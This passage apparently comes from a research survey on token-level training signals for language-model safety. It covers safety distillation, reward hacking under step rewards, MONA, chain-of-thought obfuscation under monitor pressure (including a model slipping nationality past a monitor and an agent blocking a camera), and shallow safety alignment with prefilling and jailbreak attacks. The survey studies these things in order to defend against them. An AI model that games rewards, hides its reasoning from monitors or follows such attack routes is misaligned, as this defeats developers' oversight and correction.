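| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

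OPSA kept more reasoning ability than ThinkSafe on all five models, and two of them scored higher than before training. The researchers attribute this to training on the student's own text. But the two methods also use different losses. ThinkSafe learns from one correct token at each position, while OPSA learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. OPSA also used the most effective of the 30 versions of the guidance, and only OPSA had guidance for harmless requests, which could explain much of the drop in needless refusals. The experiment therefore supports OPSA as a whole but doesn't isolate the benefit of scoring every token.

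*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) restricted the signal much further. To make a teacher, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, extracted a pattern associated with refusal, and added it to a copy of the model at every token. This teacher refuses all requests, even harmless ones, so copying it completely would ruin the student. The researchers therefore ranked tokens by how much their probability rose in the teacher compared with the original model, and kept the 50 that ranked highly most often. The student then answered 100 harmful requests, and the loss compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for those 50 tokens only.

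SafeSteer uses every position in the text, whereas a loss mask leaves some out, but it looks at only 50 entries in the vocabulary. Leaving out the other entries changes the target. For each listed token, the truncated loss is lowest when the student's probability is about 37% of the teacher's (the teacher's divided by e). If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6, the loss draws the student towards 0.22. When the researchers rescaled the 50 probabilities to sum to 1, three of four models answered fewer harmful requests, but general ability fell on all four, by as much as 4.8 points.

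On Qwen2.5-7B, SafeSteer cut the average share of harmful requests that succeeded from 4.6% to 1.5%, while the average score on five tests of general ability went from 68.9 to 69.2. On Llama-3-8B, the share fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%, and another method reached 2.49%. Using the whole vocabulary in the loss lowered mathematics and coding scores on all four models, by 0.4 to 3.9 points, which supports the claim that a narrower signal does less damage. The seven safety tests counted harmful answers but did not measure needless refusals, the obvious risk with a teacher that refuses everything.

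### The teacher's values or its wording?

A student that matched its teacher after every possible prefix would share the teacher's values as well as its wording. But training covers only a small sample of prefixes, and a student can match the teacher on those by learning only which words to use.

In one of their failed experiments, Li and colleagues chose the 50 tokens from answers that the original Llama-3-8B had written, rather than from the teacher's refusals. Most of the chosen tokens were formatting, such as paragraph breaks. The trained model inserted empty paragraphs instead of refusing, and its rate of harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%.

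Success depended on how much of each refusal the researchers used to choose the tokens. With only the first token, the list contained openers such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". With the first seven, it shifted towards "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful". Li and colleagues conclude that the longer list teaches the model why to refuse. It does move the signal from apologies to reasons, but a model can learn to write "illegal" more often without getting better at recognising what is illegal. Testing whether the model recognises harm would require pairs of similarly worded requests, only one of which is harmful.

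Fu and colleagues tested the role of wording more directly by attacking their models. In one attack, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. This never worked on the two larger Qwen3 models after OPSA, in tests covering 159 kinds of harmful request, so their refusals didn't depend on starting with a stock phrase. The teacher's corrections are strongest near the start of an answer, which may be why OPSA does best against this attack.

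The results were worse when a second language model kept rewriting the request in response to the replies. OPSA was more vulnerable than ThinkSafe to this attack on three of the five models. On Qwen3-8B with OPSA, templates that people had written to get around refusals succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts, but at least one template worked for 62% of the harmful requests, compared with 91% for ThinkSafe.

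OPSA selects guidance by how often it makes the teacher's answer safe, so guidance that produces a short, generic refusal can rank as high as guidance that makes the teacher assess the harm. The student then learns whichever kind of refusal the selected guidance produces.

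## When do models exploit finer-grained rewards?

In distillation, a student model gets its best score by matching its teacher, so the teacher's token scores are hard to game. Rewards for separate steps are easier to game, because a model can raise its score by writing whatever the judge overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking when the model's score rises without the model doing what the developer wanted to measure. Step rewards have produced some striking cases of reward hacking, although researchers first proposed them partly to prevent it.

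### The case for judging steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought made the safety case for supervising process in the essay *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022). They contrasted systems optimised for final results with systems that work in steps people can understand and supervise directly. People often can't judge a result, or would have to wait years to see it. A powerful system trained on results may also learn to make bad ones look good, and it has fewer chances to do so if people check its steps.

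*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as compression. A score reduces many behaviours to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same reward.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps in training models on school mathematics. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers and took less labelling, but correct reasoning required either step feedback or a reward model whose judgements resembled it. The best systems cut wrong final answers from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and faulty reasoning among the correct answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

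In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used about 800,000 human labels to train a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of an answer. A language model then generated up to 1,860 solutions to each competition problem, and the reward model picked one. Its pick was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but smaller controlled experiments also favored the process reward model.

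That study did not train the solver to raise its step scores. Choosing among finished solutions is a milder test of a scoring model, because the solver has not been trained on that model's scores. Reinforcement learning trains the solver to produce more of the solutions that the scoring model overrates. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developers of DeepSeek's R1 listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts.

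### Adding up the scores

Cheng and colleagues traced much of the trouble to how reinforcement learning combines step scores. Normally, each step is credited with the sum of its own score and all later ones. But when researchers use the same scores to choose between solutions, they typically judge each solution by its lowest score, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried crediting steps with the minimum instead of the sum. The scores below are invented, and the credit calculation leaves out baselines and discounting.

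| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the solution | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Multiplies two numbers wrongly | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Continues correctly from the wrong number | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When credit is based on the sum of step rewards, training on a wrong answer makes its plan more likely and penalizes the mistake only lightly. When credit is based on the minimum, the worst step sets the credit for itself and every step before it, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get no credit, since they can't change the minimum.

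Summing the step rewards taught models to write preliminary thinking without solving the problem. One answer from the training runs had three steps of preliminary thinking, then six solution steps, some of which were wrong. The sum made the thinking more likely and the wrong steps less likely, so the model could raise its score most easily by leaving out the solution. The bonus for polite words had the same fault, because every extra word added to the total.

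The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. With the sum, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. With the minimum, the average score reached 49.3% without any answer key, compared with 48.3% for training on verified final answers. Training on the step scores also took about 30% as many updates as training on verified answers to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

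However, taking the minimum only delayed the hacking. At update 270 the process rewards were still rising while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. The reward model reads from left to right, so its scores couldn't reflect that no solution would follow, and these replies contained no errors to penalise. Taking the minimum removes the incentive to add good steps, but it still favours an answer that attempts nothing difficult. The 49.3% also comes from the best saved version of the model, and a developer with no verified answers would struggle to know when to stop training.

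Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average four points, to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one test, AMC23, but two other models also gained two to three points. The sum collapsed just as early with the verified answers as without them.

Checking final answers can also miss reward exploitation. When researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards in a run that combined them with final-answer checks, the model started to produce long, repetitive answers that still ended correctly. The checker passed them, and training collapsed within five updates.

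### Padding and merging steps

A model can also change what counts as a step. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used a reward model that explains its judgement of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They turned these judgements into rewards in four ways. One formula was

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 or 0. Suppose a solution with a wrong answer has ten steps, eight of them correct. It earns 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the model adds twenty trivial steps, such as writing out a simple addition, 28 of 30 are correct and the reward rises to 0.37. In one example from the study, the model solved a problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, by splitting basic arithmetic into several calculations.

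Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a correct solution written as one step earned 1, so the model put everything into one step. Cheng and colleagues saw the same result when they subtracted a baseline that penalised answers with more steps. In both cases the model removed the step boundaries needed to grade its reasoning step by step.

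A more careful rule assigned credit only where the two judgements agreed, which meant correct steps in successful solutions and incorrect steps in failed ones. It reached the highest accuracy of the four, averaging 44.0% on three tests. But without a penalty on the number of steps, the solutions kept getting longer, and the judge found few of the errors in very long ones.

The simplest rule gave the final verdict to every token and ignored the separate step judgements. It averaged 41.1%, compared with 38% for training on verified answers. The verdict still depended on a close reading of the steps, even though every token received the same credit. Models scored 33.5% when trained with a judge that gave only a verdict and 34.0% with one that labelled steps without explaining the labels, so the written explanations seem to have mattered much more than the step labels. Two of the three tests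 are small competition sets, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Coarse credit alone did not stop models from exploiting the reward model. They learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated one that they could solve. The reward model scored the appended problem and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell to near zero. A simple program that rejected extra answers and any text after the answer stopped this.

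### When good habits crowd out the work

Unlike wrong steps in mathematics, the actions rewarded in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) were often sensible in themselves. Zhao, Cao and Hu trained an AI agent to edit film trailers, which requires dozens of turns of looking at footage and using editing tools. The simpler tasks were choosing shots, ordering them and setting their cut points. The longest task, Fine Cut, involved adding sound and transitions.

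Every run trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 50 updates. One version learned only from a score for the finished work. Two others added a process reward, in which another language model judged each turn. The weight of the process reward stayed at 0.5 in one of these and fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 in the other.

| Training | Average score, all tasks | Score on Fine Cut | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off |
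|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Process reward, constant weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Process reward, weight falling to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the constant weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent looked at more footage, reasoned longer and corrected itself more often. It also kept gathering evidence until it used up its allowance, and 44.1% of its runs ended before it had finished. The judge may have been right that each inspection was reasonable, but inspecting again was a bad use of the turn.

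Phasing out the process reward preserved much of what the agent had learned from it. The gain over outcome reward alone was largest on Fine Cut, which the researchers plausibly attribute to the untrained model mixing good and bad turns much more evenly there than on the other tasks. They judged 17% of its Fine Cut turns good and 36% bad, and a single score for a whole run rewards or penalises both kinds together. On the shorter tasks, outcome reward alone did about as well as the phased version.

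The researchers chose the interval for phasing out the reward after watching a constant reward fail. A developer working on a new task wouldn't know in advance when to phase it out. Fine Cut also had only 26 test tasks.

The study also tried self-distillation, which gave a signal that was hard to game but did not improve the student. The student scored 0.277 with reference answers as guidance, about the same as the untrained model, and 0.044 with suggestions for each turn.

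### Approval without credit from later outcomes

Some reward hacks need several actions, each of which looks harmless. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for valid tests, and later for code that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any code would pass. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests.

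Rewarding each step didn't prevent this, because later rewards still counted towards the value of earlier steps. Suppose valid tests earn 1 point, whether simple or thorough, and code that passes them earns 1 more. If the code always passes simple tests but passes thorough ones only 60% of the time, writing simple tests leads to an average total of 2 points and writing thorough ones 1.6. Training therefore favours simple tests even if the judge scores every step accurately.

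MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, cuts this link. An ordinary learner chooses an action to maximise its immediate reward plus all expected later rewards. Under MONA, the learner maximises only

immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what happens next. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.5 and simple ones 0.1, the totals are 1.5 and 1.1, and training favours thorough tests. The point for passing code trains only the step in which the model writes the code. In the experiment, the model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward than the one trained ordinarily, but it wrote much better programs.

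MONA works because it changes the goal. The safe shaping rewards of Ng and colleagues leave the best policy unchanged, so if writing simple tests maximises the original reward, it still does after shaping. MONA replaces the later reward with the overseer's opinion, which must not depend on what happened later. If the overseer waited to see whether the code passed, simple tests would earn approval too. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that the hacking can return when approval depends on outcomes.

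The same contrast appeared in two other settings. In one, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for mentions of nationality. Ordinary training led the model to get this information past the monitor, and MONA did not. In the other, a simple agent moving blocks on a grid learned under ordinary training to block the camera that counted its points. The overseer only had to withhold approval from actions it had no reason to think useful, and did not have to recognise the tricks themselves.

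The method's main drawback is that the model won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers compare this to a move the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a blunder at the time but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it. The quality of the policy also depends on the overseer's foresight, although noisy foresight worked reasonably well in the experiments. The researchers consider the dangers from current systems limited, so they don't recommend the method for training them, but present it as preparation for much more capable systems.

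MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes only a single action. A flattering answer can win the overseer's approval immediately, so training can still encourage the model to flatter and to oversell its plans. MONA also removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model could still game its rewards for some other reason.

Each run in the language model experiments had two large steps, one for the tests and one for the program. Tokens within a step still shared credit, and the protection came from stopping credit from passing between steps. If a developer applied the rule to single tokens, an overseer would have to estimate the future usefulness of each token, which seems impractical.

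### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it for signs of misconduct and may be tempted to penalise those signs as well. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They used one model to monitor another that had found ways to cheat its tests while learning to write code. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs.

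The researchers then made the monitor's judgement part of the reward. Light pressure reduced the cheating somewhat. Under stronger pressure, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention, so the monitor stopped detecting the cheating. The researchers advised developers not to apply strong optimisation pressure directly to written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has since reported a similar effect, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate what training on written reasoning does, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from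 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose hacks became more common at the same rate as the features associated with them. For every 100 hacks at the start, of which the model mentioned 89, there would be 126 at the end, with 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would see a 10% fall and might conclude that hacking had become rarer.

Google also had a comparable run from after it hid the reasoning, in which mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the lack of such mentions in the other run.

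Even when a penalty applies only to the final answer, it can make a model's reasoning less revealing, as Drori, Marks and colleagues found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025). The same parameters produce both kinds of text, so a model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking reasoning. The penalty also affects how the model is trained on the reasoning tokens before the answer. If innocent-looking reasoning tends to come before answers that escape the penalty, training makes that reasoning more common.

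The researchers tried a separate remedy for each cause. One used different models for the reasoning and the answer. The other prevented the penalty on the answer from affecting the credit for the reasoning tokens, much as MONA prevents later rewards from affecting the credit for earlier steps. These changes gave a better combination of task performance and readable reasoning than ordinary training. This use of token-level credit is unusual because it is meant to keep a signal away from certain tokens.

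### When is a dense signal safe to optimise?

Whether models exploit finer-grained rewards depends largely on what supplies the reward and whether it stays accurate as the model changes. A fixed reward model learns from answers written before the policy's training begins, and the policy soon produces text unlike them. Cheng and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues warn that when a reward model and a policy adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. A program that checks format avoids this problem, but it can check only what somebody thought to specify. A human overseer can notice new problems, but human review is too expensive to apply to every token.

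Even with an accurate judge, a model can exploit the way rewards are calculated. If each good step earns a point, the model can earn more by adding steps. Padding earns nothing if each step is instead rewarded by how much it changes the expected final score. The model can still exploit this reward, however, if the final score comes from a judge it can fool. A developer can look for such weaknesses before training by padding, splitting, merging and truncating some answers and checking whether their rewards rise.

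Tying rewards to real outcomes limits the damage from whatever the developer has missed. In mathematics, verified answers for a tenth of the problems provided this link, and in video editing, phasing out the process reward did. MONA deliberately gives up part of the link. This makes sense when the overseer's foresight is more trustworthy than the measured outcome, as in the case of simple tests, where the model had corrupted that outcome.

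Values such as candour and kindness can rarely be checked against a known correct answer. A developer can use the inspection report to check whether a summary of the used car mentions the failed brakes, but no program can confirm that a reply was considerate. The nearest substitute is for people to carefully judge a small sample of whole answers. The trailer-editing agent shows why they should judge whole answers, since someone rating sentences separately could approve every reassuring sentence in a reply that never mentions the bad news.

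Some signals are also more useful as evidence than as rewards. A model's written reasoning can help show whether other rewards have taught it to cheat, as long as the developer leaves that reasoning out of the reward. If the developer penalises suspicious reasoning, its absence may only mean that the model has stopped mentioning that it cheats.

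## Why does safety training often change only the first few words?

A model that starts its reply with "I cannot" rarely goes on to give harmful instructions, so safety training can reach its target by changing little more than how answers begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training had mainly changed the first few words of answers in two widely used model families, and called this shallow safety alignment.

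### Measuring change at each position

To find where training has changed a model, researchers compare it with its base model, the version that has only been through pretraining. They give both models the same request and the same beginning of an answer, then calculate the KL divergence of the trained model's next-token prediction from the base model's. They repeat this at every position and average each position's results over many answers. Suppose only two words are possible at the first position, and the trained model gives the refusing one a probability of 0.98 while the base model gives it 0.05. The divergence there is 2.84. If only two words are possible at a later position, and the trained model gives one of them a probability of 0.6 while the base model gives it 0.5, the divergence is only 0.02.

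Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer that the trained model should not continue, and measured how far its predictions diverged from the base model's at each token of the answer. For Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted the rest much as the base model did.

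Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with either "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize" lowered that figure to 14.4%, and starting them with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered it to 2.1%. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining seldom go on to help.

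Safety training that changes only the first few words is easily undone. Once something gets the model past its usual opening, little else stops it from giving a harmful answer, and later fine-tuning can quickly change those first few tokens.

### Where the training signal never reaches

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that first token, at 1. The whole answer then has a probability of 0, so the training would look completely successful on a test that only counts harmful answers.

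Ordinary training data does little to correct this because it rarely includes answers that begin with harmful text. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a set of harmful instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening that could be penalized. Scoring every token instead of the whole answer would not help, because there would be almost no harmful tokens to score.

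DPO does train on harmful answers, as the rejected answer in each pair. But its loss depends on an answer's log-ratio summed over its tokens, and a large enough drop in the first token's probability can lower that sum enough without any change in the probabilities of later tokens.

### Is alignment only a matter of style?

Shallow safety fits a broader claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and human judges found its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

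Only 13 of the examples dealt with harmful requests. The model still responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit. A few examples seem to be enough to teach a model how to refuse, but not to recognise every request it should refuse.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis by having a trained Llama 2 model answer 1,000 prompts and checking how the base model ranked each token in the answers. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The largest differences were mostly in tokens related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The two models differed less later in the answers.

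This count understates the change in behaviour, because the base model was given the trained model's answer up to each point. One different word at the start can lead to a different answer, and the base model may then agree with every word that follows. The text used for the comparison also matters. Agreement on the later words is harmless in a good answer about dog breeds, since both models have learned the facts, but in a harmful answer it is the weakness that Qi and colleagues found.

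Later studies challenged the hypothesis's claim that models learn almost all their abilities in pretraining. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that improvements in style levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data. Fine-tuning also let models learn and use facts from after their pretraining.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They took a base Llama 2 and trained only its output layer, the last step that turns the network's internal state into token scores, to imitate the chat version. This reproduced all of the chat version's gains in safety and avoiding toxic text, but on average only 58% of its gain in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness. In one example, the modified model set out a bakery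 bill in the same orderly way as the chat model, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

The new output layer removed almost all the divergence from the chat model over roughly the first ten tokens. Later differences were harder to reproduce. The study supports the idea that safety training makes a shallow change, but its test used openly harmful questions, which a stock refusal can handle.

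In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that critics had been free to choose their own meaning of "superficial". They propose measuring superficiality by the length of the shortest program that uses the pretrained model to reach a given score on a task. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of parameter changes. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought the base version of Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school mathematics. None of the three base models they tested had started above 29.6%.

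On this definition, continued gains from more data don't refute the hypothesis, because a higher target score may need a longer program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that replacing the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so a change that this method fails to reproduce may still be shallow. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not safety. A short program can also change many tokens. For example, the instruction "answer in French" takes a few bytes and changes nearly every word of the response.

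### Why later tokens teach the model little

Even when developers train on complete refusals, most of the change may occur in the opening. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain this through the gradient in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume that after some point in an answer, the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. After "I cannot fulfill your", for example, the base model already predicts "request" with near certainty, so the gradient from that token is small.

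The proof starts from the conversion of raw scores into probabilities. When one token has nearly all the probability, a small change in the scores hardly moves any of the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues show that the overall size of this sensitivity is below √(2ε). If C limits how strongly the raw scores respond to the model's parameters, the gradient of the next-token probabilities must be smaller than

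C√(2ε)

With ε at 0.02, the square root is 0.2, so the gradient is below 0.2C. The maximum for any prediction is 0.5C, which requires two equally likely words. The bound is also loose. If the only candidates have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the sensitivity is about 0.04.

Lyu and colleagues extend the argument to repeated updates in supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each update barely changes the predictions for later tokens, so the gradients at those tokens remain small in the next update. Their theorem describes light training better than long training, because it requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of updates grows, which effectively caps how far the parameters can move.

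Real models are much less certain than the theory assumes. The researchers used the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to measure next-token probabilities in refusals and harmful answers to 256 requests. The average probability rose sharply after the opening but settled closer to 0.5 than to 1. They call this a "soft" version of their assumption and note that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are acceptable.

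But the bound is useless when ε is 0.5, because it equals C, twice the largest value the gradient can have. It falls below that maximum only when the probability is above 87.5%. In fine-tuning, a token with probability 0.5 still receives half the maximum push on its raw score.

A different assumption could explain the same pattern. Suppose the base model is equally likely to continue "I cannot" with "help" or "assist", and the example refusals also use each word half the time. The pushes towards the two words then cancel over many examples, as they do in the policy gradient, so the model has nothing to learn at that position even though it is uncertain about the next word. On this view, how much the model learns from the rest of a refusal depends on whether the refusals continue as the base model would have continued them, which average token probabilities cannot show.

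### Training on recoveries

If training data rarely contains harmful prefixes, a developer can add them. Qi and colleagues built examples in which an answer starts with harmful text and then switches to a refusal. They masked the loss on the harmful text. They used no harmful text in half of the cases and between 1 and 100 tokens of it in the other half.

Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained further on 256 such examples, together with harmless requests and its original answers to them. Afterward, it diverged more from the base model at later token positions, and attacks succeeded less often.

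| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attack success, answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Attack success, automated search for text to add to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Attack success, altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Wins on AlpacaEval | 51.8% | 49.5% |

The first two tests closely resemble the training examples, so the other two are better evidence that the protection generalises. Fine-tuning on harmless data also reduced the new model's safety less than the original model's. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the protection.

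### Protecting the opening

The second remedy from Qi and colleagues accepts that safety depends on the first tokens and keeps later fine-tuning from changing them. It multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by a weight:

wₜ = 2σ(βₜ log [π_safe(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)])

π_safe is the model before the new fine-tuning, and a larger βₜ means a stricter limit. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was. The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.02 if it is the third in the answer and 0.89 if it is the thirtieth.

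After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of test requests without the weights and 4.6% with them. Fine-tuning on the harmless task of summarising conversations raised the rate to 23.4% without the weights and 3.2% with them, and the summaries were nearly as good with the weights. The weights reduced performance more in mathematics, where Llama's accuracy was 37.4% with them and 41.7% without, though Gemma's accuracy did not fall.

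The method suits a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers. It does not protect against someone who has the model's parameters, since they can fine-tune it with an ordinary loss. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) has a similar aim but constrains a small set of safety-related words instead of the first positions.

### Spreading the change through the answer

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages to try to make it differ from the base model throughout an answer. The paper measures how much safety training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with staged training. This means a typical unsafe token became roughly 27 times less likely after ordinary training and 8,000 times less likely after staged training. Staged training also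 made the model more resistant when an answer started with unsafe text.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attribute shallow safety to a training signal that weakens over the course of the answer. Early tokens serve as context for everything after them, so more terms of the loss affect how the model handles early tokens than late ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence between the trained and base models fell from about 1.8 near the start of the answer to 0.5 later on.

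The proposed remedy penalises "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the trained model does, during further training on harmful requests. Across Llama and Qwen models, attack success fell by 48% to 98%. An earlier version, which applied the penalty while the model was generating text, cut the success of one attack from 47.5% to 0.2% and raised the divergence to between 6 and 10 at every position.

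The attack results are impressive, but base-favored tokens are weak evidence of incomplete learning. Each model's probabilities sum to 1, so wherever the two models' probabilities differ, some tokens must be more probable under the base model, even after perfect training. Most of the base-favored tokens Bach and colleagues found were punctuation, formatting and common words, so much of the added divergence may have little to do with harm.

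### Moving the decision into the open

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *ShallowDefend*. They reasoned that if a few early tokens determine the rest of the answer, a developer should put an explicit decision there. Their model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then writes "comply" or "refuse", and then replies.

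The researchers built each training conversation from a request they already knew to be harmful or harmless, so a program could check the model's label. The reward was simply 1 for the right label followed by a reply, and 0 otherwise. The tests used conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. XSTest and XSB measure needless refusals.

| Model | Safe answers | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, XSB |
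|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Told to use the format | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Told to use the format | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Safety rose sharply, but so did needless refusals. The attackers also followed fixed scripts instead of adapting to the new defence. On conversations written by human attackers, the trained Llama model was safe only 58.5% of the time, up from 38.0%.

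Ma and colleagues then compared the trained model with the untrained one using the same format. The two models' divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. When the researchers masked the reply and trained only on the tokens up to the decision, the model still became robust, though it refused needlessly somewhat more often. A signal on a small part of the answer was therefore enough to change the rest.

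To check that the decision controls the reply, the researchers overwrote it. When they set it to "refuse", even the untrained models always replied safely. When they set it to "comply", the untrained models mostly complied, while the trained ones remained much safer, which means training had also changed how they replied. But when harmful text followed a decision to refuse, the trained Llama model resisted only short passages, weakening gradually as they got longer, and Qwen3 did little better than before training.

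### Depth is not the same as judgement

The KL divergence measures how much a model's predictions have changed, regardless of the kind of change. A model that learned to put a warning in every sentence would differ from its base model throughout a response but might still be unable to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. Resistance at later positions is useful because it lets a model stop after a bad start. It is evidence of where in a response a behaviour holds, but establishing what triggers the behaviour requires a separate test.

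A model's choice of first token can depend on everything it has computed while reading the request. Suppose one user asks how to reset the password on their own router, and another asks how to reset a neighbour's without being noticed. A model could help the first user and refuse the second, and nearly all of its divergence from the base model could still be at the first word. If it kept making this distinction when the requests were reworded and after further training, that would be better evidence of a value than if it included warnings throughout both answers.

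Models that reason before answering also seem to settle early on whether to refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open models at the first token of their reasoning. Given one request the model later refused and one it later answered, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The first token itself predicted very little, so the classifier was relying on what the network had computed from the prompt. After about a fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed.

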